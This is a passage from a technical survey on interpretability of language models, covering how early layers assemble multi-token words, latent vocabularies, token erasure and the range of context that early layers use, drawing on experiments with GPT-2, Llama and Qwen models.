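To study longer words, they split words into up to six fragments and compared pairs that differ only in the first fragment, such as "ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion" and "part", "ic", "ipa", "tion". This time they copied the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, to find the layer where it contained enough information to recover the word. The patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words of two fragments and by layer 6 for words of six. Going from two fragments to three added about three layers, and each further fragment added less than one.

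The distance from the differing fragment to the end of the word matters, as well as the word's length. In three-fragment words, the patch reached 80% at layer 5 when the first fragment differed, but at layer 3 when the middle one did. This suggests that information about the first fragment travels partly through the fragments in between. Busigin and Pinter tested this by replacing the stream at the middle positions of a successful run with the stream from the failed run. Both runs have the same tokens at these positions, so any harm must come from information the positions had received from the first fragment.

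Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and this window shifted about one layer later with each position to the right. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity at the last position by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. In the longer words, this drop was larger than the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately (1.6 times as large for five fragments), so the middle positions are partly redundant as relays.

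The definition of a word-level boundary specifies the vector at a word's last fragment but not the vectors before it. The relay helps explain what those earlier vectors contain. For example, the vector at "h" in "unhappiness" probably contains something about "un", at least for a while. An analyst who keeps only the last vector of each word must therefore place the boundary after the relay has finished, which happens later for longer words.

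### Why GPT-2 takes longer

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiments on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention brought information to the last fragment, and the MLPs that mattered most were in the same layers or soon after. The depth at which this happened varied a great deal between models and varied with how they encode position.

GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT add a learned vector for each absolute position to the input. Llama 2, Gemma 2, GPT-J and Pythia use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares so that their match depends on the distance between tokens. The patch closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers in the models with rotary encoding, but took 5 to 10 in those with learned absolute positions. BLOOM, which lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows, fell in between. The table gives the first layer at which the patch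 reached 80% in eight of the models.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | Distance penalty | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 17 |
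| OPT 6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 14 |

Size doesn't seem to explain the split. The three Pythia models range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and all reach 80% at layer 3 for words split into two fragments. Training data and tokenizer don't explain it either, since GPT-J and GPT-Neo share both. But the comparison includes no pair of models that differ only in position encoding, so the finding is a correlation across twelve models, the newest from 2024.

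Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative position can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first compute which token that is. They haven't tested this. The weights of GPT-2 small complicate the explanation slightly because layer 0 already attends more to nearby tokens, though favoring the last few tokens is less precise than attending only to the previous one.

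The comparison also limits what one can conclude from those weights. Kamoda and colleagues thought they might have captured the main mechanism of detokenization in GPT-2 small's first layer alone. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, however, patching the entire stream at the last position after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, compared with 60.5% in Llama 2 7B. GPT-2 small may differ from the larger GPT-2 models, but it seems more likely that its first layer starts a process that takes several more layers to finish.

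### Does the model look the word up?

Kaplan and colleagues also describe two stages, but they call the second one retrieval. They propose that attention gathers the fragments and the MLPs then fetch the word from an internal lexicon. To test this in Llama 2 7B, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and used the logit lens to find MLP outputs at the suffix that resembled the whole word. Setting these outputs to zero, in about 5% of layers, reduced the share of words they could read from the residual stream from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

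This test is partly circular, because the same lens selected the outputs and scored the result. In a second test that avoids this problem, the researchers split country names into fragments and asked the model for the capitals. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the MLP outputs that resembled the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random ones. The MLP outputs therefore carry the word in a form the model uses, but they could do so whether the MLP stored the word or computed it from the fragments.

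Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$, the normal setting, and then declined. They concluded that the absence of a threshold or step rules out discrete key-value retrieval, in which the MLP would match its input to a stored key and return its value.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the scaling takes place after the MLP has produced its output. Call the output $m$, the rest of the stream $r$, and the whole word's vector $c$. Leaving later layers aside, the similarity is

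$$\cos(r + \alpha m,\, c) = \frac{r \cdot c + \alpha\, m \cdot c}{\lVert r + \alpha m \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}$$

For any fixed $m$, this changes smoothly with $\alpha$ unless the sum passes through zero. Suppose the MLP only looked words up and returned a vector with the direction of $c$ and the length of $r$. If the similarity is 0.78 without that vector, it rises smoothly to 0.94 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.98 at $\alpha = 2$. If the stored vector also contains something unrelated to the word, the curve can peak and then fall, as the measured one did. In the real model, later layers could have introduced their own threshold, so the smooth curve is some evidence that they respond gradually to the strength of the MLP's output, but it provides little evidence about how the MLP computed that output.

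A better test would change the attention signal going into the MLP in small steps, from the signal for "err" to the signal for "po", and check whether the MLP's output shifts gradually from one word to the other or jumps. A gradual shift would be evidence against a strict lookup but compatible with a soft one, in which the MLP returns a combination of many stored vectors, each weighted by how well it matches the input.

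Kaplan and colleagues hold something close to the soft view. They call the lexicon "soft", expect several vectors to combine into a word, and contrast this with a key-value dictionary. One of their results is also evidence against a table that needs an exact match. When they introduced typos, so that "development" might reach the model as "de", "vel", "p" and "oment", the last fragment's state was still closer to the correctly spelled word than to any other about 40% of the time at the best layer. The two groups probably disagree less about the mechanism than the word "retrieval" suggests.

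### Artificial splits and real ones

The main weakness of Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments is that they cover only words the tokenizer would normally leave whole, because measuring canonicity requires a single-token version for comparison. Llama 2 will rarely have been trained on "poor" split into "po" and "or". Rare words, technical terms and many names are always split into several tokens, so they have no single-token vector for comparison.

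To study real splits, Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 words from Wikipedia text that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer cuts in two. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0, as here), the last fragment attended more to the fragment before it than a single-token word did to the preceding token. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended less. The timing fits the patching results, although attention weights alone don't show what information moved. The researchers also fed hidden states from real multi-token words back into the model as input, which gives a separate estimate of when a word is complete.

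Canonicity is also limited because it compares the model with itself. A split word might have a vector unlike that of the whole word and still work well in later layers, but canonicity would count it as a partial failure. Some of the splits in the lowest fifth, where agreement is 24%, may be cases like this.

Most of the experiments also used words without surrounding text, but this seems to matter less. Busigin and Pinter found a single direction in the stream after layer 2 that separates splits that will succeed from those that will fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. The same direction had an AUROC of 0.91 on different words inside Wikipedia sentences. It worked less well deeper in the network, presumably because the stream at the last fragment contained more information from the rest of the sentence there.

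*Kronecker Embeddings* reports a result that at first seems to conflict with this. In a much smaller model, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters trained on 2.5 billion tokens, the first two layers did not group related words such as "run", "runs" and "running". Among a word's ten nearest neighbors, 28% belonged to its word family at the raw embedding, 27% after layer 0, and 16% after layer 1. The neighbors of "nation" changed from "Nation", "world" and "population" to "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks".

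This is evidence that early layers don't sort the vocabulary by word structure, at least in a model of this size. It says less about whether they join fragments, because a model can turn "po" and "or" into the vector for "poor" without placing "poor" near "poorer". The first two layers may also be too early to show joining, since the model has GPT-2's architecture and the larger GPT-2 models did not finish assembling even two-fragment words until layer 7.

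## Whether later hidden states can serve as input

If the early layers combine "un", "h" and "appiness" into a single vector for "unhappiness", it should be possible to skip that step by giving the model the finished vector at the start. The substitution test checks this with Patchscopes, by taking the residual stream $h$ at the word's last fragment after some layer and inserting it into a second prompt at layer 0, in place of a row of $W_E$. If the model treats $h$ as the word, then $h$ works as input, even though the model never received such a vector as input in training.

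Kaplan and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 7B with the prompt that has the model repeat a word. They take this result and those of two related experiments as evidence that the model has a latent vocabulary, a set of words and phrases that it represents as single units even though its tokenizer splits them. If they are right, a word-level boundary a few layers into the network reflects how the model represents words, as well as being convenient for description.

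### What passing the test proves

A correct repetition shows that $h$ identifies the whole word and that the network can extract the word starting from layer 0. It doesn't show that $h$ contains the word's meaning, because a list of the fragments would be enough to repeat them. It also doesn't show that $h$ contains only the word. The state at "appiness" in "her unhappiness" could reflect "her" too, and the repetition prompt wouldn't reveal this. In ordinary text, later layers can also attend to "un" and "h" directly, so they may not use $h$ to get the whole word even if they could.

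It is also unclear whether a vector that passes works as input to layer 0 or just survives the early layers. After the insertion, the stream entering layer $m$ at that position is

$$r^{m} = h + \sum_{k<m} \left(\mathrm{Attn}^{k} + \mathrm{MLP}^{k}\right)$$

The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector that normally enters layer 5 is probably longer than a raw embedding. The early blocks rescale their inputs, so their outputs have roughly the usual size, which may be small compared with $h$. If so, layer 5 would receive nearly the same vector in the second run as in the first, and the model could succeed because its middle layers process that vector much as usual, without the early layers using it as an embedding. Shrinking $h$ to the length of a typical embedding before inserting it would help distinguish the two explanations.

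### Evidence from Llama 2 7B

Kaplan and colleagues first checked whether hidden states distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four fragments. To make nonwords, they shuffled the fragments between words but kept each one in a position where it normally occurs, so "ing" stayed at the end. They then classified the hidden state at each last fragment by its four nearest labeled neighbors. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and peaked at 89% after layer 12 (layer 13 in their numbering). On the second-to-last fragment of longer words, it reached only 61%.

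The lower figure is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the classifier just detects fragments that often occur together, since the earlier fragments of a real word also often occur together. It doesn't fully rule this out, because the state at the second-to-last fragment reflects one fewer junction between fragments, so there is less chance that an unlikely junction will reveal a nonword. The classifier's errors, such as labeling "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word, also suggest something more gradual than a list of known words.

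In the second experiment, they randomly split single-token words into two to five pieces, kept the preceding 100 tokens of the original text as context, and found the input embedding closest to the hidden state at the last piece. After layer 14 (their layer 15), the closest of the 32,000 embeddings was the original word's more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of the words, the original word's embedding was the closest at one or more layers. The closest embedding can still be far from the state, so the result shows that the state identifies the word, but not that it could replace the embedding.

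*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports results that fit with this. Across 20 benchmarks, instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance when the researchers split the text at random in ways the tokenizer never would, and 90.8% when they split it into single characters. Models could do this by assembling each word at its last piece, or by attending to all the pieces whenever they need them.

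Kaplan and colleagues used the repetition prompt, which is the actual substitution test, on words that the tokenizer really splits. Llama 2 7B repeated the word correctly 64% of the time with vectors from after layers 4 to 6 (layers 5 to 7 in their numbering). For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with a vector from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's latent vocabulary may lack the other 22.6%. The three other models they tried, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, showed similar trends across layers.

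These figures are for real words only. Running the repetition prompt on the nonwords from the first experiment would be a useful control. If the model repeated nonwords almost as often as real words, the test would be measuring how well a state records the last few tokens, and the results would support a window boundary as much as a word-level one.

### Turning hidden states into vocabulary entries

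A vector that works as input in one artificial prompt may not work in ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues tried to add multi-token words to the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B. They gave each word one new row in both the input and output matrices and left the rest of the model unchanged. For each word, they ran the repetition test at every layer and kept the state $h$ from the earliest layer $\ell$ where the test succeeded, leaving out words that failed at every layer.

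They did not use $h$ itself as the new row. For each layer, they passed every existing token $t$ through the model on its own, recorded its state $h_\ell(t)$, and found the orthogonal matrix that best maps these states to the tokens' embeddings $e_t$:

$$T_{\ell} = \arg\min_{T^{\top}T = I} \; \sum_{t \in V} \lVert T h_\ell(t) - e_t \rVert^2$$

An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect vectors but can't stretch them, so it preserves the distances between word vectors. They applied $T_\ell$ to $h$ and rescaled the result to the typical length of an embedding to get a first version $\hat e$ of the new row. They computed the output row in the same way, using a second matrix fitted to the output embeddings.

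The last step was a short training run. They describe it as 20 million tokens, but the number and length of the sequences they give come to about 5 million. The run adjusted only a correction $W_E$, which starts at zero and is the same for every new word, so that $e = \hat e + W_E \hat e$, and a similar correction for the output rows. As a baseline, they ran the same training on the same words, starting from the mean of the fragments' embeddings.

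They then measured the percentage of the model's top next-token predictions that were correct. When the next word is an added one, the model can predict either its new token or the first of its old fragments.

| Text | What counts as correct | Original model | Mean of fragments | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | All tokens | 52.2 | 47.3 | 51.9 |
| | Added words, new token or old fragment | 32.2 | 17.8 | 28.4 |
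| | Added words, new token only | – | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| PubMed abstracts | All tokens | 51.7 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| | Added words, new token or old fragment | 28.0 | 17.1 | 25.9 |
| | Added words, new token only | – | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | All tokens | 53.5 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| | Added words, new token or old fragment | 41.3 | 11.9 | 41.4 |
| | Added words, new token only | – | 11.7 | 40.2 |

Accuracy over all tokens is the most relevant measure for the input boundary, because the new vectors are part of the context from which the model predicts everything else. It fell by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, while the text became 10.5 to 14.5% shorter in tokens. The means of the fragments' embeddings did much worse, so the hidden states contain something about the word that those embeddings lack. But the results cover only words that had already passed the repetition test, which were about 10,100 of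 14,100 candidates in the English text and about 700 of 4,400 in the Arabic.

The procedure needs a fitted map and further training, which also weakens the claim that the raw hidden state is already an input vector. Measuring how far $T_\ell$ is from the identity matrix, and how much accuracy drops when each step is left out, would show how different the two formats are.

They fitted the map only on single tokens passed through the model alone, whose states are essentially context-free residual states, yet it worked for the last fragments of split words. This suggests a slightly different conclusion, that at layer $\ell$ a split word and an ordinary single-token word have states in much the same format. A word-level boundary at that depth needs only this similarity, so the format at layer $\ell$ doesn't have to match the format at layer 0.

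### Newer models and other languages

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tried the method in 14 languages, mainly on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some of these languages need new vocabulary far more than English does. For example, the Qwen3 tokenizer uses almost ten times as many tokens for Odia text as for the same content in English. As before, the researchers added words that passed a repetition test and compared different starting vectors, but this time they trained each new row separately.

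For most languages in non-Latin scripts, mapped hidden states did better than the mean of the fragments on topic classification and reading comprehension, with gains of around 20 points for several of them, while the mean did best for languages in the Latin script. Hidden states also did poorly for languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Māori. A plausible explanation for the difference between scripts is that fragments in the Latin script often have some meaning of their own, while a fragment in other scripts may be only part of a character. The mean of such fragments contains little information about the word, so the hidden state can add more, provided the model has learned to assemble the word.

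The advantage was smaller in two smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B and TinyAya-Global. It also wasn't clear in translation from English, where mean embeddings scored slightly higher in four of the six languages Mehta and colleagues report, though they consider the automatic score unreliable for these languages.

Passing the repetition test predicted more than repetition. Mehta and colleagues compared words that passed with vocabulary items chosen by frequency, initializing both with mean embeddings. In the five heavily fragmented languages they compared, the words that passed gave a better balance of accuracy and text length. Part of the difference may be because frequency-based selection also adds many pieces of words, which are harder to use as units.

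Mehta and colleagues also found that pieces of words can pass the test. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The state at "ay" already worked as "Lay" in the first layer, and the state at "la" worked as "Layla" in the fifth. They call this subword detokenization and describe the model's lexicon as compositional, with pieces as steps toward the word. This makes the test less useful for locating a word-level boundary, because an analyst who stopped at the first passing state would sometimes take a prefix as the unit.

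When they added such pieces to the vocabulary as well, they got two to three times as many new entries from 1,000 training sequences. But the same piece often had different states in different words, as "the" does in "they" and "either", so these states aren't a function of the piece alone. For each such piece, they had to choose one state or average them. Choosing the state from the earliest successful layer usually worked better than averaging. In Odia, for example, it scored slightly higher on reading comprehension, 63.0% compared with 62.0%.

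A word can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to the vector. Across four sizes of Qwen3.5, the method generally shortened text more in larger models, but the 4-billion-parameter model fell below the trend. Mehta and colleagues suspect that this model tends to start writing reasoning text instead of repeating the word. Likewise, Llama 2 7B never repeated 22.6% of words, and some of these failures could be due to the prompt rather than a gap in the model's latent vocabulary.

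### Training an input vector directly

It is possible to ask how well any single input vector could replace a word's fragments, without requiring it to come from a hidden state. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, kept the model frozen and trained a vector $e$ for each new word. They minimized

$$\sum_{i} \left\lVert r_i(e) - r_i(t_1, \dots, t_n) \right\rVert^2$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the original fragments, $r_i$ is a late hidden state at position $i$, and the sum covers the later tokens that can attend to the word. This is a more demanding criterion than repetition because it concerns the word's effect on the rest of the text.

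On biomedical questions, eight models averaged 66.5% with the original fragments, 60.8% with mean embeddings and 64.6% with the trained vectors. The differences were larger when the models had to define the new words. A larger model rated 95.8% of the definitions as correct with the original fragments, 18.6% with the means and 74.4% with the trained vectors. The 74.4% includes one model where the training failed completely. Adding a next-token objective to prevent this raised the figure to 83.3%. For names and phrases such as "spill the beans", the figures were 90.0%, 6.7% and 64.6%.

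So a single vector at layer 0 can mostly replace the token vectors of a split word. But these vectors were found by training, so their existence doesn't show that any hidden state is one of them. The remaining gap may be partly due to the small amount of data, at most 25 short snippets per word. With 100 snippets, two models using trained vectors for 5,000 French tokens scored within 0.2 points of the original tokenization on multiple-choice questions. The gap is wider for phrases, perhaps because a phrase is harder to compress into one input vector, or because the model ordinarily keeps using the separate words.

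Some input vectors may not need to be stored separately. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz show in *Vocab Diet* that adding a fixed offset to the embedding of a base form such as "walk" can give a usable vector for a variant such as "walked", in both the input and output spaces. A latent vocabulary could therefore cover many more words than the model stores individually.

### Token erasure

If later layers use the assembled word, they may no longer need its fragments in their original form. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found signs of this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained linear probes on ordinary text to take the hidden state at one position and identify nearby tokens, including the token at that position and the three before it. They then applied the probes to names that the models could produce correct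 facts about, such as "Star Wars".

At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for both the current token and the previous ones. At "Wars", for example, the probes became much less accurate at identifying both "Star" and "Wars". The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names, but it was also sharp at the last token of words split into multiple tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure and interpret it as a trace of the process that forms lexical units.

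They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$. Let $\delta(t, i)$ be the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the true token at position $t+i$. The score is

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + S_1 + S_2}{2n+1}, \qquad S_k = \sum_{t=p}^{q} \sigma_{t,k}\,\delta(t,-k)$$

where $S_1$ covers the token just before each position and $S_2$ the one before that. The sign $\sigma_{t,k}$ is $+1$ if position $t-k$ lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it lies before it. For "Star Wars", the score rises if "Star" and "Wars" become harder to read at "Wars", and falls if the words before the name do too. An algorithm then divides each document into the segments with the highest scores.

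On 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 recurring sequences for Llama 2 7B. Of these, 44.9% were split words or names, including "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota", but the list also contained "the Park" and "0 Women". The method recovered only 1.6% of the split words in the articles and 1.6% of the names. For Llama 3 8B, about 5% of the sequences were words or names, and recall was at most 0.1%. Some of the other sequences, such as "gold medalists", could be genuine units, and Feucht and colleagues point out that there is no authoritative list to check against. Even so, recall is very low compared with the 77.4% of split words that Llama 2 7B could repeat from a single state. Recall also depended heavily on the layer, falling to 0.2 or 0.3% for Llama 2 7B with layer 5 or 13 instead of layer 9. Erasure is therefore a poor way to find out which words a model treats as units, although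 the effect is clear on average.

The name "erasure" also suggests more than a linear probe can show. A probe reads a token's identity from one fixed set of directions, learned from text where most positions don't end a name. If the model moves the identity of "Star" into other directions at the end of "Star Wars", the probe will fail even though the information is still there. Feucht and colleagues checked that the probes were trained on enough of the relevant tokens, but this doesn't rule out that the model encodes identity differently at the ends of names. Training a new probe on only those positions would be a better test. Even if that probe failed, a nonlinear method might succeed, since a state that identifies the film also determines both words of its title.

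In the repetition experiment, Llama 2 7B could usually write out every fragment of a split word in order from a single state at the end of the word, which is direct evidence that the fragments often remain recoverable. Those states worked best after layers 4 to 6, while the erasure score uses layer 9, so the two results don't cover exactly the same depth. They are consistent if the model replaces a record of separate tokens with a code for the whole word. That replacement would also limit how far into the network a one-token boundary can work. After the early layers, a table with one row per token would poorly describe the state at the end of a word or name, because by then even the current token is hard to read in the usual way.

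## How much surrounding text the early layers use

Many positions in ordinary text, such as those at "of" or a comma, don't end a name or a word split into several tokens. An explanation that starts at the output of layer 4 has to account for the vectors at these positions too. A window boundary covers them only if the vector at every position depends almost entirely on the last $k$ tokens.

This claim goes further than detokenization, which concerns only words and names, but researchers sometimes use that term for both. For example, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses "detokenization" for a whole first stage of processing in which the model integrates local context.

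In *Do Early Layers Specialise in Local Processing?* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed and tested the idea that early layers mainly use nearby text. While studying how a model recalls facts, they had noticed that the text before a name had little effect on the early layers. For instance, putting "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" barely changed the residual stream at the end of the name. They reasoned that raw tokens are an inconvenient format, so a model might convert them into a more usable one before combining information from distant parts of the text. If so, text more than about ten tokens back would matter only after the first 10 to 20% of layers.

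### Cutting the prompt short

To test this, they took arbitrary prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text, and recorded the residual stream at a token. They then cut the prompt to the last $k$ tokens, ran the model again, and compared the two streams at each layer:

$$s_{\ell}(k) = \cos\left(r^{\ell}_{\text{full}} - \mu_{\ell},\; r^{\ell}_{\text{last } k} - \mu_{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the mean stream over all tokens. We subtract it because residual vectors often share a large component. Suppose the shared component has length 3 and two tokens add orthogonal vectors of length 1 to it. The cosine of the full vectors is $9/10 = 0.9$ even though the tokens have nothing specific in common, and centering reduces it to 0.

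With five tokens of context, the median similarity was much higher in early layers than in late ones, but still below 1. It fell gradually from layer 0 to layer 10, then roughly leveled off. Ten tokens of context usually didn't bring it close to 1 either. The researchers call this a soft specialization.

Even when two centered vectors $x$ and $y$ have a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the squared length of $x$ is orthogonal to $y$. The part of $x$ that lies along $y$ has length $0.9\lVert x \rVert$, so it accounts for only $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of the squared length. If the stream held 100 independent pieces of information of equal size, about 81 would remain after the cut. Later layers might also depend on the other 19 more than their size suggests.

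Just after layer 0, the few tokens before the current one already account for a good part of the residual stream. The researchers cut the prompt to the current token and a start-of-text token, which gives the context-free residual state. Even just after layer 0, this state was much further from the full-prompt state than the five-token state was. This is evidence against a trivial explanation for the high similarity in early layers, that the current token's embedding makes up most of the stream and each layer adds only a small update. If that were so, cutting the prompt would change little at first, however far back the layers read, and the context-free state would be almost as close to the full one as the five-token state is.

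This control shows that nearby text matters early, but it can't show that distant text comes in later. If every layer read from all distances but gave more weight to nearby tokens, five tokens would still do better than one, and the similarity would still fall as the updates accumulated. The curves for five and ten tokens fall over much the same layers, and most of the ten-token curve's drop comes by layer 10. The ten-token run lacks only text from further back, so a good deal of that text must enter the stream in layers 0 to 10. In Pythia 2.8B, the 32-layer model used in the team's work on facts, the first 10 to 20% would be only the first three to six layers. Keeping 50 or 100 tokens of context would be a better test. If early layers ignore distant text, their similarity should then be close to 1, while that of late layers stays lower.

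The similarity rose again in the final layer. The researchers guess that the middle layers gather long-range information for use at later positions, and that the last layer can drop it because predicting the next token depends mostly on nearby text.

### One name, layer by layer

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) show the same gradual widening at a single position. They ran Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama, on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and took the hidden state at "Wales" after each early layer. They inserted it at the same layer of a second prompt, at a placeholder that followed three other subjects, each with a short description. The model then described whatever the inserted vector seemed to represent. They count layers from 1, so their layer 6 is layer 5 here.

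| Layer (their count) | What the model described | Words it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title for queens | Princess of Wales, no particular person |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales, no particular person |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles | Diana, Princess of Wales |

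For "Alexander the Great", the readings at "Great" first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and then Alexander. Across the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a set of factual questions, the descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly less similar. The researchers suspect the decline occurs because the placeholder's own early-layer states remain in the second prompt and can interfere. The least popular subjects scored much lower throughout.

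A reading is what the rest of the model can extract from the vector, so some of the description may come from the layers that run after the insertion. A vector for "Diana, Princess of Wales" needn't contain the fact that she married Prince Charles, for instance. The example also covers only a short span, since the name is four words and a comma. In it, the window grows to about five tokens over six layers, which fits both a word-level boundary and a window boundary. The example doesn't show whether those layers read anything from outside the name.

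### Punctuation and common words

The truncation test has a long tail of tokens with very low similarity, which the medians don't show. Nanda and colleagues sorted the tokens by type and found that punctuation changed the most. With ten tokens of context, similarity after layer 0 was already substantially lower for full stops, commas and newlines, and notably lower for common words such as "of", "the" and "they". It was extremely high for other alphabetic tokens.

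They suggest that long-range processing can start earlier for common words because their meaning is clear at once, whereas alphabetic tokens are often fragments that the model must join before it can do much else. Other possible explanations are that pronouns collect information about the person or thing they refer to and that commas summarize the sentiment of a clause longer than ten tokens.

Another proposed explanation is that part of the effect is an artifact of cutting the prompt. An attention head has to put its attention somewhere, even when no token is useful to it. Models sometimes use an early full stop or newline for this and give it a very long vector. Cutting the prompt can turn an ordinary full stop into an early one, which can change its vector drastically even if the vector never contained information from distant text.

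Later work supports the broad difference between kinds of words. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families and found that the preceding text is easiest to reconstruct from a single token's states when the token is a determiner or punctuation mark, and hardest when it is a noun. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, put 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and measured how much each word's state varied between sentences. They tested ten models, the newest being Qwen3.6-27B. The states varied most for words that carry little information of their own, judged by how little those words shift the model's answers to a set of questions.

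The pattern held among words with the same number of tokens, so the need to join fragments can't be the whole reason content words absorb less context. In the same study, animate nouns such as "student" changed the state of "who" more than that of "which". This fits the idea that pronouns collect information about what they refer to.

Punctuation is less consistent across models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) intervened on punctuation tokens and found them both necessary and sufficient for GPT-2's performance at several layers. This held far less for a DeepSeek model and not at all for Gemma. A window that is too short for commas in one model may therefore be long enough in another.

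### Long-range attention in layer 0

The strong form of the claim, that early layers do only local work, is false for GPT-2 small. Nanda and colleagues themselves mention its layer-0 head that detects repeated tokens. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* separates the effects of position and content in each of that layer's twelve heads and sorts the heads as follows.

| Heads in layer 0 | What they mainly attend to |
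|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Roughly the last five tokens |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | A broad stretch of text, with weights that decay over about 50 tokens |
| 1, 5 | Earlier copies of the current token |
| 11 | Unclear |

The six broad heads behave much alike, so one can approximate their combined output at position $i$ as a weighted average,

$$\sum_{j \le i} p_{ij}\, g(t_j)$$

where the weight $p_{ij}$ depends on distance and $g(t_j)$ is a vector for each token. The average ignores word order, but it is enough to recognize a topic or a language from the words that occur. The first MLP has neurons that read it, including one for religious text and one that separates British from American contexts. The approximation predicts fairly well whether such a neuron fires, though not exactly how strongly. GPT-2 small therefore starts to identify the kind of text in its very first layer, alongside the heads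 that join fragments. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that heads in later layers fall into the same basic kinds, local and slowly decaying, so the range of attention doesn't sort neatly by depth.

Engineering work on larger prompts gives similar evidence about first layers. To save time, some systems store the keys and values for a passage, which are the vectors that attention reads, and reuse them when the passage appears in a new prompt. A passage processed alone has lost all the text before it, much as in the truncation test. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) works out the effect on a first-layer head exactly. If the head gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to earlier passages, then losing them changes its output by

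$$\alpha\,(o_{\text{cross}} - o_{\text{own}})$$

where $o_{\text{cross}}$ is what it reads from the earlier passages and $o_{\text{own}}$ what it reads from its own. (A further term covers the change in the passage's position.) In three models, the average $\alpha$ rose with the number of earlier passages in all nine settings tested. First-layer attention thus reaches back across whole passages, though a large share of attention can still have a small effect if the two outputs are similar.

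### How context use changes with depth

Local and distant text may both enter at layer 0 and still matter in different proportions at different depths. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured this by swapping one word at a time in GPT-2 small and recording how much the states at later positions changed. A mixture of two curves described the effect of a word $\Delta$ places back:

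$$\theta(\Delta) \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

The exponential part fades quickly and the power-law part slowly. The median $b$ fell from 4.4 in the second layer to 0.7 in the sixth, so one word back the exponential part kept about 1% of its strength in the second layer and about half in the sixth. The weight $c$ of the power-law part rose from 0.11 in the first layer to 0.27 in the eleventh. In early layers mainly distance mattered, as an input boundary with a fixed $k$ requires, while later layers also adjusted their windows to sentence boundaries.

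These curves help explain why ten tokens of context aren't enough. With values close to those of the first three layers ($c = 0.1$, $a = 1$, $b = 4.4$), a word ten places back has only 1% of the effect of the current word, but there are many words at least that far back. If the effects simply added up, the words from 10 to 599 places back would together have a third of the effect of the ten nearest.

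More recent measurements agree that the use of context grows with depth:

- Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimated how much information the states of Llama 3.2-1B hold after 1, 2, 4 and up to 1,024 tokens. The estimate rose with the length of the text and then leveled off, sooner in shallow layers. They infer that each layer has an implicit context window. A limit on the amount of information is not a limit on distance, however, and they note that the window need not be one continuous stretch of text.
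- Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, read next-word predictions from the inner layers of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Early layers' predictions were closer to those of a bigram model, which sees only the previous word, and later layers' were closer to those of a strong model with the full context.
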